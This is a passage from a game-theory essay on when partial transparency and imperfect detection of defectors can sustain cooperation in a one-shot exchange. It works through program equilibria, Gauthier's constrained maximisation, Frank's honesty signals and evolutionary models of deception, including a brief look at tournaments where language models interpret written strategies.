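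A trader can often make a detector stricter, which catches more defectors (raising *q*) but also turns away more cooperators (raising *f*). Suppose a strict setting gives *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3, a moderate setting gives *q* = 0.45 and *f* = 0.1, and a lenient setting gives *q* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.02. On the strict setting, *q* is above the threshold of about 0.53, and honest traders earn 1.4. On the moderate setting, *q* is above the threshold of 0.4, and they earn 1.8. The lenient setting would give them 1.96, but *q* is below the threshold of about 0.35, so they would not stay honest. The traders do best with the setting that turns away the fewest cooperators while still deterring defectors.

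The assumption of independence doesn't matter here. A trader's payoff is the gain from receiving minus the cost of sending, so honest traders earn 2(1 − *f*) even if their false alarms always coincide. The assumption would matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the cost of cooperating depends on what the other player does.

Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, work through a similar example. Each player adopts a code of conduct, which is a complete plan of play, and receives a noisy signal of whether the other player has adopted the same one. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Players who follow the code "cooperate unless the signal indicates a different code" earn 5 − 4*f* each, and a player who always defects against that code earns 6 − 5*q*. Following the code is strictly better when *q* > 1/5 + (4/5)*f*. With no false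 alarms the threshold is 20%, lower than in the sack game, because a defector gains only 1 if undetected and loses 4 if detected.

Block and Levine also show that repetition makes weak detection more useful. Suppose the sack traders exchange twice, with no false alarms. Each keeps both sacks after an alarm, and otherwise sends the first sack and then copies what the other did. A disguised defector who keeps both sacks gets at most 3, less than the 4 he could earn honestly. He does better to send the first sack and keep the second, which earns him 2 + 3 = 5 if the salt trader fails to recognise him. If she does recognise him, he gets nothing for the sack he sent and ends up with −1. When she recognises him with probability *q*, his average is 5 − 6*q*, which is no more than 4 if *q* ≥ 1/6. The second exchange halves the required detection rate, as it does with Block and Levine's payoffs, where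 the rate falls from 20% to 10%. With many exchanges, even a very small chance of recognising a defector is enough.

### Experiments between no disclosure and full disclosure

With a single detection rate, all defectors are equally easy to detect. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments in which some pairs of programs are harder to tell apart than others. They used the same eight programs and payoffs as in their study of full disclosure, but adapted each program to act on a belief about which program it is facing. For each candidate opponent, the program computes what it would do if it were certain of facing that candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates to which it would send, and sends if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called the caution parameter. At caution 0.8, a program sends only if it assigns a total probability of at least 80% to those candidates.

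The beliefs came from two families of signals. Behavioural signals compare what two programs do by counting how many of the eight possible opponents they treat differently. The unconditional defector differs from the unconditional cooperator in all eight cases, but from the proof-searcher in only three. Syntactic signals compare the programs' code by counting the edits needed to turn one program into the other. The proof-searcher and its reverse are close by this measure because they differ only in the swapped actions.

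In both families, a belief assigns the most probability to the true program and less to programs that differ more from it. The researchers could make a belief sharper or more spread out. To compare the families, they defined a transparency level. The opponent is initially equally likely to be any of eight programs, and the level is the share of that uncertainty that the signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the program. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

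They then listed all the equilibria at each level, in steps of 0.01, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at level 0.47 is mutual defection. At level 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The next table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

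| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each jump is sharp because the programs follow a fixed rule. As beliefs become clearer, a program switches from keeping to sending only when its total crosses the caution level. At caution 1, cooperation needs full transparency, because any less certain belief gives some probability to the unconditional defector, and no conditional cooperator would send to that program.

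Every simulated population reached full cooperation once transparency was high enough to make it an equilibrium, even though mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below that threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations cycled and both programs cooperated about a fifth of the time.

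The thresholds also depend on the assumption that certain short proofs do not exist. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears between those ranges and the high range. Duclaux and colleagues do not claim a single threshold in that case, and they leave open whether more transparency generally supports more cooperation.

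### What the eight programs leave out

A transparency level measures how much a signal reveals about which program the opponent is, and most of that information may concern differences that don't affect this exchange. The level of 0.48 is therefore not comparable to the detection rate of 1/3.

The thresholds also partly reflect how the programs use their beliefs. At every level above 0, the true program is the most probable candidate, so a program that acted on the most probable candidate would always identify its opponent correctly, even at level 0.01. All eight programs instead apply the caution rule, which treats the whole belief as real uncertainty. The experiments therefore show how much clarity this kind of cautious program needs, and a program that interpreted its beliefs better might need less.

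For the same reason, the experiments show that the converse of the theorem is false. At caution 0.8 and level 0.47, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so every deviation is detectable, yet all the equilibria are still mutual defection. Making disguises imperfect removes the theorem's obstacle to cooperation, but the programs also have to respond to the difference in beliefs.

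The most important omission, as in the study of full disclosure, is a perfect mimic. The eight programs all behave differently, and the behavioural signals are calculated from what the programs really do, so a defector cannot produce the proof-searcher's signal. If we added a ninth program that always keeps but produces the same signal as the proof-searcher, the clearest possible signals would identify every program except those two, and the transparency level would be about 0.93 by the researchers' measure.

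However, two proof-searchers could no longer cooperate in equilibrium. Each would receive a belief that gives probability 1/2 to the other being a proof-searcher and 1/2 to it being the mimic. At any caution above 0.5, both would keep. At a lower caution, both would send, and either owner could then submit the mimic and get 3 instead of 2. The theorem excludes every kind of cooperative equilibrium, so it requires a look-alike for every program, but a single look-alike is enough to prevent a particular pair from cooperating in equilibrium.

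### Information that changes with conduct

The mimic shows that a signal can reveal almost everything about a program and still not support cooperation. The salt trader needs a signal that changes when the grain trader's conduct changes. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström on contracts for workers whose effort the employer cannot observe. Holmström found that an additional signal can improve such a contract only if it provides information about the worker's effort that the outcome does not already reveal.

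In the sack game, we can calculate how strongly the signal has to respond. Suppose the grain trader replaces an honest program with one that is less likely to send, by an amount Δ, and that the change raises the probability of an alarm by *r*. He saves Δ on average, because each sack costs him 1. He also loses 3*r*, because each additional alarm costs him a sack of salt. The change is unprofitable or neutral exactly when

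*r* ≥ Δ/3.

If there are no false alarms, a complete defector has Δ = 1, which gives the threshold of 1/3 again. A trader who keeps his grain only one time in ten has Δ = 0.1, so the alarm has to catch him at least one time in thirty. If a deviation is undetectable, *r* = 0, so any reduction in sending is profitable. Traders will therefore cheat occasionally if the detector catches blatant defectors but misses occasional cheating.

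Very little information about an opponent can be enough to support cooperation, if it is the right kind. In the model of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player's policy receives only one noisy number, which measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest case, a policy cooperates if that number is below a cut-off, and the difference between two policies is the distance between their cut-offs. If a player lowers their cut-off to cooperate less often, this difference grows, and the other player's policy may defect in response. Such policies can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike policies that always cooperate or that cooperate more with opponents who are *less* like them.

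Other signals vary with features unrelated to conduct. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short written strategies. In each round, one player can either share a sum equally with another player or take all of it. A language model makes the choice by reading the second player's strategy and then applying the first player's. A player can therefore write a strategy that shares only with those who would share in return.

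Glass calls two strategies behaviourally equivalent if they act the same way towards every opponent and every opponent acts the same way towards them. A strategy that responds differently to two such opponents is responding to something like style, labels or an agreed keyword. In the sack game, a reader who distrusted clumsy writing would raise false alarms against honest traders who write badly, and a defector could avoid detection by writing well.

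Unlike a program that checks for identical copies, a language model can recognise a cooperative strategy in unfamiliar wording, but it sometimes misreads one. Glass reports that strategies with aggressive tests for exploiters occasionally turned against cooperative opponents. Such errors hurt the player who is misread, because receiving one share in these tournaments is worth about as much as giving up five. A strategy therefore has much to gain from being easy to read.

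With the same payoffs, the calculation used for the sacks implies that a fairly weak detector would be enough, since the others would only have to recognise a disguised taker about one time in five. But the tournaments cannot show whether a language model would manage this, because the model always applies the same text that the other player has read. A player who wants to take everything has to state this in the submitted strategy, or at least submit one that the model interprets that way when it decides.

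## Dispositions that others can partly read

People often form some idea of each other's character before they trade. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that this is enough to make honesty advantageous, even for someone who cares only about their own gain. His argument compares two dispositions a person might have.

### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action gets him the most, given what he expects the other side to do. In the sack game, he always keeps his sack. A constrained maximiser cooperates conditionally. She sends her sack if she expects the other trader to send his, even though she could get more by keeping it.

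Someone who cooperates only to protect a reputation is not a constrained maximiser in Gauthier's sense, because they are doing whatever benefits them most. If two traders knew that they would exchange sacks exactly ten times, either type might copy the partner's last move for nine rounds, but only a constrained maximiser would still send their sack in the tenth.

Gauthier treats the disposition as something a person can choose, and asks which choice is better. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two opposing arguments Gauthier set out about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. The familiar argument for straightforward maximisation is that the salt trader does better to keep her sack whatever the grain trader does.

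Gauthier rejected this argument because it holds the grain trader's action fixed while the salt trader's disposition changes. A constrained grain trader who can see the salt trader's disposition sends her his grain if she is constrained and keeps it if she is not, so she gets 2 if she is constrained and 0 otherwise. Against a straightforward grain trader, she gets 0 either way. So when dispositions are visible, constrained maximisation never does worse than straightforward maximisation and sometimes does better.

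### From transparent to translucent agents

The conclusion follows easily if agents are transparent, but nobody is. Parfit (2001) remarked that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while being prudent, because others would admit us to their agreements and we could break our promises whenever that benefited us. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. Others can read them better than chance, though not with certainty, so a deceiver would sometimes fail to hide their true intentions during negotiations. Gauthier then had to show that the conclusion still holds when agents are only partly readable.

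Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *e* be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for another constrained maximiser and is exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers among the people a trader might meet. In all other cases both traders keep their sacks and get 0.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r* and then gets 2 with probability *p*. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r* and then loses 1 with probability *e*. On average she gets

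2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*e*.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting constrained ones, so he averages 3*re*. Constraint therefore pays if 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*e* > 3*re*. Dividing by 2*re* gives

*p*/*e* > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Gauthier scales payoffs so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The sack game's payoffs then become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the condition stays the same.

| Share of constrained maximisers *r* | *p*/*e* must exceed |
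|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

If everyone else is constrained and they always recognise each other, *e* must be below 2/3, which is equivalent to the earlier detection threshold of one third. The requirement becomes stricter as constrained maximisers become rarer, because each then meets more people who might exploit her and fewer who might cooperate. When they make up a tenth of the population, straightforward maximisers must succeed in exploiting constrained ones less than a sixth as often as constrained ones recognise each other.

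The formula leaves out cases in which one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her, so that she sends her sack and he keeps his. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. In the sack game this helps Gauthier's case, because in a one-sided exchange one trader loses 1 and the other gains 3, an average gain of 1. Suppose each recognises the other with probability 0.8, independently. Both do so with probability 0.64, which gives each an average gain of 1.28 by Gauthier's reckoning. Exactly one does so with probability 0.32, and including these cases raises the average to 1.6.

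### When both sides choose a disposition

Franssen's criticism is more serious. The formula takes *r*, the share of constrained maximisers, as given, as if a single rational person were joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If the other trader is also choosing a disposition, *r* depends on the traders' own choices.

The choice between dispositions is then a game of its own. With *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, the average payoffs are:

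| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 1.6, 1.6 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| **Straightforward** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both traders are constrained and one where both are straightforward. A trader does better to be constrained only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other is constrained too. Gauthier's argument therefore changes the problem but doesn't fully solve it. Two rational traders who can partly read each other may both become constrained, but neither has a reason to if each expects the other not to.

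Talking beforehand would help no more than it does in Aumann's version of the stag hunt, because even a trader who intends to stay straightforward gains if the other becomes constrained.

### What the driver has to see

Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows how much such arguments depend on agents being readable. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He never does what would be worse for himself, so he will not pay once he is home. He also cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. The driver sees that he would break his promise and leaves him in the desert.

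If the traveller were the kind of person who pays, he would be home and only a little poorer. But if the driver could read nothing in his face, she would stop equally often for travellers who would pay and those who wouldn't, and the ones who pay would end up with less money. Being trustworthy helps a traveller only to the extent that it makes the driver more likely to stop for him.

The traveller can gain from being someone who would pay even if the driver is only slightly less likely to take people who wouldn't. Suppose his life is worth a thousand times the reward to him, and the driver always takes people who would pay. If she refuses the others at least one time in a thousand, he does at least as well by being someone who would pay.

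The driver will ignore what she reads in travellers' faces unless she is much better at reading them than that. Suppose the trip costs her 1 and the reward is worth 3, so she gains 2 from a traveller who pays and loses 1 on one who doesn't. She should take anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of paying. Suppose also that half of all travellers would pay, and that she judges either kind correctly 60% of the time. A traveller who looks dishonest still has a 40% chance of paying, so she takes everyone, and dishonest travellers lose nothing by being partly readable.

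The driver passes by after a bad impression only if her impressions are right more than two thirds of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, trustworthy travellers get a lift 70% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%. So "the driver can read your face" has to mean that she reads it accurately enough to act on what she sees.

The traveller's face also has to reveal what he will do at his front door, not only what he intends in the desert, since he could change his mind on the way. Gauthier argues that if it is in our interest to be trustworthy, it is also rational to act on that disposition, even when keeping a promise leaves us worse off. Parfit disagrees. Whether paying is rational doesn't matter to the driver, as long as the traveller pays.

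### Why both types survive

The economist Robert Frank asked in 1987 whether a self-interested person who could choose their own preferences would want a conscience. In his model, honest and dishonest people differ on average in some visible sign, such as a tendency to blush. The two groups overlap, so the sign is an imperfect guide, and examining it takes effort. Frank concluded that neither type would drive out the other.

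A simplified version for the sacks shows why. Suppose traders meet at random, and honest traders can pay 0.1 to examine a partner, which for now we assume always exposes a dishonest one. An honest trader who examines no one loses 1 whenever her partner is dishonest, while one who examines everyone pays 0.1 per partner instead. Examination is therefore worth its cost when more than a tenth of traders are dishonest.

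If the dishonest share rises above a tenth, honest traders check everyone, dishonest traders get nothing, and their numbers fall. If it falls below a tenth, honest traders stop checking, dishonest traders get 1 more than honest ones, and their numbers rise. At a tenth, honest traders do equally well whether or not they check. If they check about 37% of the time, both types earn 1.7 and the shares stay the same.

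If an examination catches only half of the dishonest traders, it is worth paying for only when at least a fifth of traders are dishonest, so the dishonest share settles at a fifth. In general, the share settles at the cost of checking divided by the detection rate, provided that detection is good enough to limit dishonesty. Cheaper or more accurate checks reduce dishonesty but don't eliminate it unless checking is free, because honest traders stop checking when nearly everyone is honest.

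### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that arguments like Gauthier's assume what they need to explain. They require that people can bind themselves in advance to a way of behaving and that others can see they have done so. Anyone who could make such a visible commitment would have no trouble cooperating, just as Schelling's buyer had no trouble once he had made an enforceable bet that the seller knew about. But it is difficult to explain how a person could do this without a contract or a court.

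In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier does not explain how his agents are supposed to internalise a disposition to constrain themselves. They may decide that being trustworthy would be useful, but that decision does not make them trustworthy.

Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, raises a logical problem with the assumption that others can see an agent's disposition. Gauthier considers two dispositions, but there must be others, such as sending to everyone, or sending only to straightforward maximisers. A full description of a constrained maximiser then has to specify how she treats people with those dispositions, which creates still more dispositions. Some might do better than hers. A trader who cooperated with constrained maximisers but cheated people who send to everyone would earn more than she does wherever such people exist, as PrudentBot does among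 programs.

No list of possible dispositions can be complete if everyone can see everyone else's disposition exactly. Suppose a complete list existed, and each disposition on it specified how to treat every other disposition and its own kind. We could then define a new disposition that, when it meets any disposition D, does the opposite of what D does when it meets another D. The new disposition treats D differently from how D does, for every D on the list, so it is not on the list. Models that treat dispositions as programs avoid this problem because they include only rules that someone can write as a program.

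Wärneryd's solution is to limit what traders can see about each other. They see only whether another trader is "friendly", where friendly traders are exactly those who send to friendly traders. There are now four possible rules: send to everyone, send only to the friendly, send only to the unfriendly, and send to nobody. Two traders who send only to the friendly both get 2. If one of them switches to sending to everyone, he still gets 2. If he switches to either unfriendly rule, the other trader sees the change and keeps her sack, and he gets 0. The pair is therefore in equilibrium. Neither trader can tell a conditional cooperator from someone who sends to everyone, but each needs to know only how the other would treat a cooperator.

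This removes the logical difficulty, but it does not explain why the label would be accurate. In the earlier example with coloured seals, a defector could use the same red seal as everyone else. Wärneryd doubts that people have a more reliable label. People who described their own dispositions would have reason to lie. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would do better than anyone else.

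Frank's work contains the best replies to both parts of the objection. First, people may not choose their dispositions. Someone who expects to feel guilty about cheating expects to lose something by reneging, the *L* of the earlier sections, and cannot decide to stop feeling guilty when it would be convenient. Second, others may be able to see these dispositions. Wärneryd himself cites the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that people find it hard to lie without giving themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control. Frank also argued that such signs could have arisen for other reasons before anyone used them to judge honesty, so evolution did not have to produce the signs and the ability to read them at the same time.

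These replies show that a conscience others can read is possible, but not that it can be read reliably enough, since mimics would also gain from getting better at faking one. How well people can read each other is therefore partly an empirical question.

### Leaks and the fear of being seen

The way a trader makes decisions can also make her readable. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two large firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward, being sued is very expensive, and each firm does better by suing, whatever the other does. But each firm must discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose a firm expects its rival to sue if it learns of the firm's plans. The firm then does better not to sue if the chance of a leak, multiplied by the cost of being sued, exceeds the reward for suing. With the payoffs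 of the sack game, the chance of a leak must exceed one third. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

Nobody in this example has a conscience or a face that reveals their intentions, so the example avoids much of Binmore's objection. But the rival must learn of the plan in time to respond.

In standard game theory, a player who considers switching from sending to keeping assumes that the other player's action will stay the same. Halpern and Pass let each player have beliefs about what the others would do if she switched, which makes many more choices defensible. They show that, without limits on these beliefs, reasoning about rationality rules out a choice only when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other choice. Sending a sack can bring as much as 2 and keeping one can bring as little as 0, so a rational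 trader may send.

The models also differ on punishment. A program can carry out a threat even if that harms its owner. In the stricter version of Halpern and Pass's model, players believe that others would remain rational after any change of plan, so they fear only punishments that would be rational to carry out. This makes no difference in the sack game, because keeping a sack is a rational response to someone who is about to keep theirs.

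In this model, a player's choice depends on how readable she believes she is, and she may be wrong. *Translucent Players* uses this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. A player believes that her partner will detect a change of plan with probability α and will otherwise cooperate with probability β. She expects 3β − 1 from sending and 3(1 − α)β from keeping, so sending is better if αβ > 1/3. If she thinks that half of all partners would cooperate, sending is better only if she puts her chance of being detected above two thirds.

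The model fits several experimental findings. In games where everyone can contribute to a shared pool, people contribute more in larger groups, which the model predicts because more people might notice. If each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every member, and a player sets α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, contributing is worthwhile only in groups of at least twelve. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that about 90% of people defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. A player who knows the other's choice doesn't have to worry that her own plans will affect it.

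But players who sit at separate computers can't see each other's faces, so the explanation assumes that people bring a belief formed in everyday life into the laboratory. Work by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues offers some support for this, since it found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. However, the model does not include a measurement of α, and concern for other people's welfare would produce the same patterns in these games. If the explanation is right, some people cooperate because of a mistaken belief, and a trader who learned how well she could hide her plans would lose this reason to cooperate.

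### How well people read each other

In 1993 Frank, Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise a defector. Groups of three strangers talked for up to half an hour. Each person then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others and predicted what the other would do. About a quarter of all choices were defections, but when players expected a partner to defect, the partner did so more than half the time. The predictions were clearly better than guesses, though far from perfect.

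Later experiments gave mixed results. Joseph Manson and colleagues reported in 2013 that people could not detect defectors after small talk with strangers. In 2016, Adam Sparks and colleagues reported accurate predictions from face-to-face meetings between players who knew about the game in advance. One possible explanation is that people can sometimes tell what someone plans to do in a game they both have in mind, but not what sort of person they are in general. That would weaken Gauthier's argument, which needs others to recognise a lasting disposition.

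The largest body of evidence concerns lies in general. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 judges, without special equipment or training, decided whether people were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and accepted 61% of true statements.

If the sack traders could do no better, cooperation would fail. With a detection rate of 0.47 and a false-alarm rate of 0.39, an honest trader would average 1.22 and a disguised defector 1.59. At that false-alarm rate, the traders would have to recognise about 59% of defectors for honest traders to do as well as defectors. The judges in these studies mostly saw or heard strangers for a short time, and the liars often had little to lose. People who have known each other for years may do better, but two traders who meet only once are much more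 like the strangers.

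## When the ability to deceive evolves or is chosen

The detection rates in the earlier models are fixed. But traders who lose salt to liars have a reason to get better at reading faces, and liars have a reason to get better at controlling their own. Detection rates therefore depend partly on this competition between honest and dishonest traders.

### Preferences and their mimics

Economists often study this competition with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. People in these models act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread, through inheritance or imitation of successful people. A dislike of cheating can spread if partners can see it, as they can with Frank's honest blushers.

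Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, points out that this visibility rewards mimics. Wherever an honest-looking preference earns more, a hybrid that looks honest but cares only about sacks earns even more. Selection therefore favors such hybrids, and he concludes that once signals can evolve too, "all bets are off".

Robson and Samuelson (2011) develop the criticism in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, in a passage that Heller and Mohlin (2019) quote in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. They argue that signs of feeling such as tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, which defenders of these models usually cite, are themselves products of evolution, and so is the connection between the signs and the feelings. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they write, because animals mimic each other and some people live by misleading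 others about their intentions. They consider the approach incomplete until one model covers the evolution of preferences, signals about preferences and reactions to those signals.

### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) had already shown how much a new signal can change. It deals with games that have several evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that resist any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses them. The stag hunt is an example. With Aumann's payoffs, a population of hare hunters is stable at 7 each, although stag hunters would get 9 each. The handshake upsets it as follows:

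1. A few mutants appear who give a costless signal that nobody else uses, such as a whistle.
2. When a mutant meets someone who doesn't whistle, he hunts hare and gets 7, the same as everyone else.
3. When two mutants meet, both hear the whistle, hunt stag and get 9.
4. The mutants never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so they spread.

A hunter who whistles and then hunts hare gets 8 when paired with a mutant, less than the 9 he would get by hunting stag. Once the mutants are established, such cheats can't displace them.

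In the sack game, the handshake begins the same way. Everyone keeps their sacks and gets 0, until a few traders start whistling and send their sacks only to others who whistle. If these traders make up a tenth of the population, they average 0.2, so they spread among the defectors. But a trader who whistles and keeps his sack gets 3 from each of these traders and averages 0.3.

Let *h* be the share of traders who use the handshake honestly and *m* the share who fake it. An honest whistler averages 2*h* − *m* and a faker 3*h*. The faker always does better by *h* + *m*, because he keeps his sack each time he meets another whistler. Once there are more than two fakers for each honest whistler, the honest ones average less than 0 and do worse than traders who never whistle. They die out, the whistle no longer signals cooperation, and everyone keeps their sacks again.

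Another group could then start over with a new signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) analysed cycles of this kind in a Prisoner's Dilemma with cheap talk. The handshake can also fail from the start if the existing population already uses every available signal, or if it responds to the new signal in a way that hurts the newcomers.

### Deception as a costly skill

Faking a whistle takes no resources, but deceiving someone in Heller and Mohlin's model requires skill, which does take resources. Each person's type consists of a preference over the outcomes of the game and a level of sophistication, numbered from 1 upward. Level 1 requires no resources, and each higher level requires more than the one below, without limit. These resources could be the energy that a larger brain uses, or the time that someone spends learning to deceive instead of learning a trade.

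People meet in random pairs. If their levels differ, the more sophisticated person deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses the action that best satisfies their own preferences, given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

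A population is stable in this model if all its members do equally well and no small group of newcomers can do better. Mutual defection is not stable, because of a version of the secret handshake. Suppose every trader keeps. Newcomers at the highest existing level could send to each other and keep with everyone else, and they would get 2 whenever they met each other. Unlike with the whistle, a faker at that level can't join in, because people at the same level can see each other's preferences.

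Heller and Mohlin prove that in any game like this one, where no two outcomes give the same payoff or the same total, a stable population must play efficiently, maximising the sum of the two payoffs. In the sacks game, only mutual sending does this. They also show that everyone in such a population must be at level 1. A higher level lowers an agent's payoff and brings no benefit when everyone behaves in the same way, so a newcomer at a lower level would do better.

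A stable population of cooperators therefore has no skill at spotting liars. Its only protection is that lying is expensive.

### How expensive lying has to be

Let *k*ₙ be the cost of level *n*, and let *s*ₙ be the probability that someone at level *n* deceives someone at level 1. The published paper defines the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio of one to the other:

*c* = min *k*ₙ/*s*ₙ, over all levels *n* from 2 upwards.

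Suppose a trader at level *n* arrives among level-1 cooperators. If he deceives his partner, he keeps his grain and gets 3. If he fails, he sends it and gets 2. His average, after paying for his skill, is

3*s*ₙ + 2(1 − *s*ₙ) − *k*ₙ = 2 + *s*ₙ − *k*ₙ.

This is no more than the cooperators' payoff of 2 exactly when *k*ₙ/*s*ₙ is at least 1. Cooperation is therefore stable if and only if *c* ≥ 1, where 1 is the gain from keeping a sack while the other trader sends one. In other games, *c* must be at least the corresponding gain.

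Here is one case, assuming that levels above 4 all cost more than 1.25:

| Level | Cost *k*ₙ | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Ratio | A newcomer averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The lowest ratio is 1.25, so cooperation is stable. If people at level 3 became better liars and succeeded 55% of the time, the ratio for that level would fall to about 0.91. A newcomer at level 3 would then average 2.05, and cooperation would no longer be stable. No other outcome would be stable either, because newcomers can always invade a population that plays inefficiently. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when people of different levels coexist and cooperation partly breaks down.

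The liar in this model is harder to deter than the disguised defector of the earlier sections, who lost the salt whenever someone recognised him. The liar knows whether his deception has worked before he decides whether to send his sack, so if it fails he can still send the sack and lose only what he gave up for the skill. Suppose deception succeeds 40% of the time and the skill reduces his payoff by 0.3. A defector who always keeps his sack averages 3 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9, less than the 2 he could earn honestly. One who sends his sack whenever his deception fails averages 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 2.1.

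Whether cooperation is protected also depends on the stakes. If the traders exchanged ten sacks instead of one, the gain from cheating would be 10. That is far more than a trader must give up to acquire the same skills, so the sacrifice would not be enough to protect cooperation.

An earlier draft, *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the more sophisticated person always deceives the other, and no population is stable if the efficient action is not a best reply to itself. Sending is not a best reply to sending, so the draft rules out any stable population in the sack game. In the published formula, deception that always succeeds makes *c* equal to the cost of level 2. The two versions therefore agree if this cost is less than 1, and Heller and Mohlin stress in the draft that it may be very low. If the cost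 is 1 or more, cooperation is stable under the published theorem even against liars who never fail.

### When equals cannot read each other

Both versions assume that people at the same level see each other's preferences accurately. The draft also considers the opposite assumption, that people at the same level can't see each other's preferences at all. Any strict equilibrium, in which a player would lose by changing action alone, is then stable even if it is wasteful. The most sophisticated people also always play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In the sack game, mutual defection is therefore stable and cooperation is not.

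The 2019 paper examines cases between always and never seeing the other person's type. When there is no deception, each person privately sees the other's type with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is unstable for any *p* below 1, however much effort deception takes. Mutual defection is also unstable for any *p* above 0, so these games have no stable population when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

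The sack game suggests a reason. If newcomers keep their sacks only one time in a hundred, cooperators can deter them only by preferring to keep their own whenever there is any chance at all that the other trader will keep. Heller and Mohlin give their cooperators such preferences in their main model. These preferences do no harm while everyone can identify their partners, because cooperators recognise each other and send. But if a trader sometimes can't identify hers, a few cheats anywhere in the population are enough to make her keep her sack, even from honest partners. With more tolerant preferences she would go on sending, but she would also send to newcomers who rarely cheat, and they would do better than she does.

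This requirement is much stricter than the detection rate of one third for disguised defectors. The programs in that calculation follow a fixed rule after an alarm. The people in Heller and Mohlin's model have fixed preferences and choose the action that best satisfies them, given their beliefs about the partner.

### Sophistication as a defence

Cooperators who are harder to fool can survive if their preferences depend on whom they face. In an extension of the 2019 model, a trader might want to send her sack only to people of exactly her own type. The extension again assumes that people see each other's types accurately when there is no deception.

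Suppose level 2 costs 0.3 and deceives level 1 90% of the time. Cooperators at level 1 are then vulnerable even if they send only to their own type, because they get 2 and a newcomer at level 2 averages 3 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.4. Suppose also that level 3 costs 0.9 and deceives level 2 only 40% of the time, and that all higher levels cost more than 1.3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 then costs another 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A population of level-2 traders who send only to their own type is therefore stable, and each earns 1.7.

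A newcomer at level 3 gets 3 when his deception succeeds. When it fails, the others recognise him as an outsider and keep their sacks, so he averages at most 3 × 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.3. A newcomer at level 1 saves the cost of level 2 but can't deceive anyone, so he gets at most 0. Everyone in the population continues to bear the cost of a skill they never use on each other.

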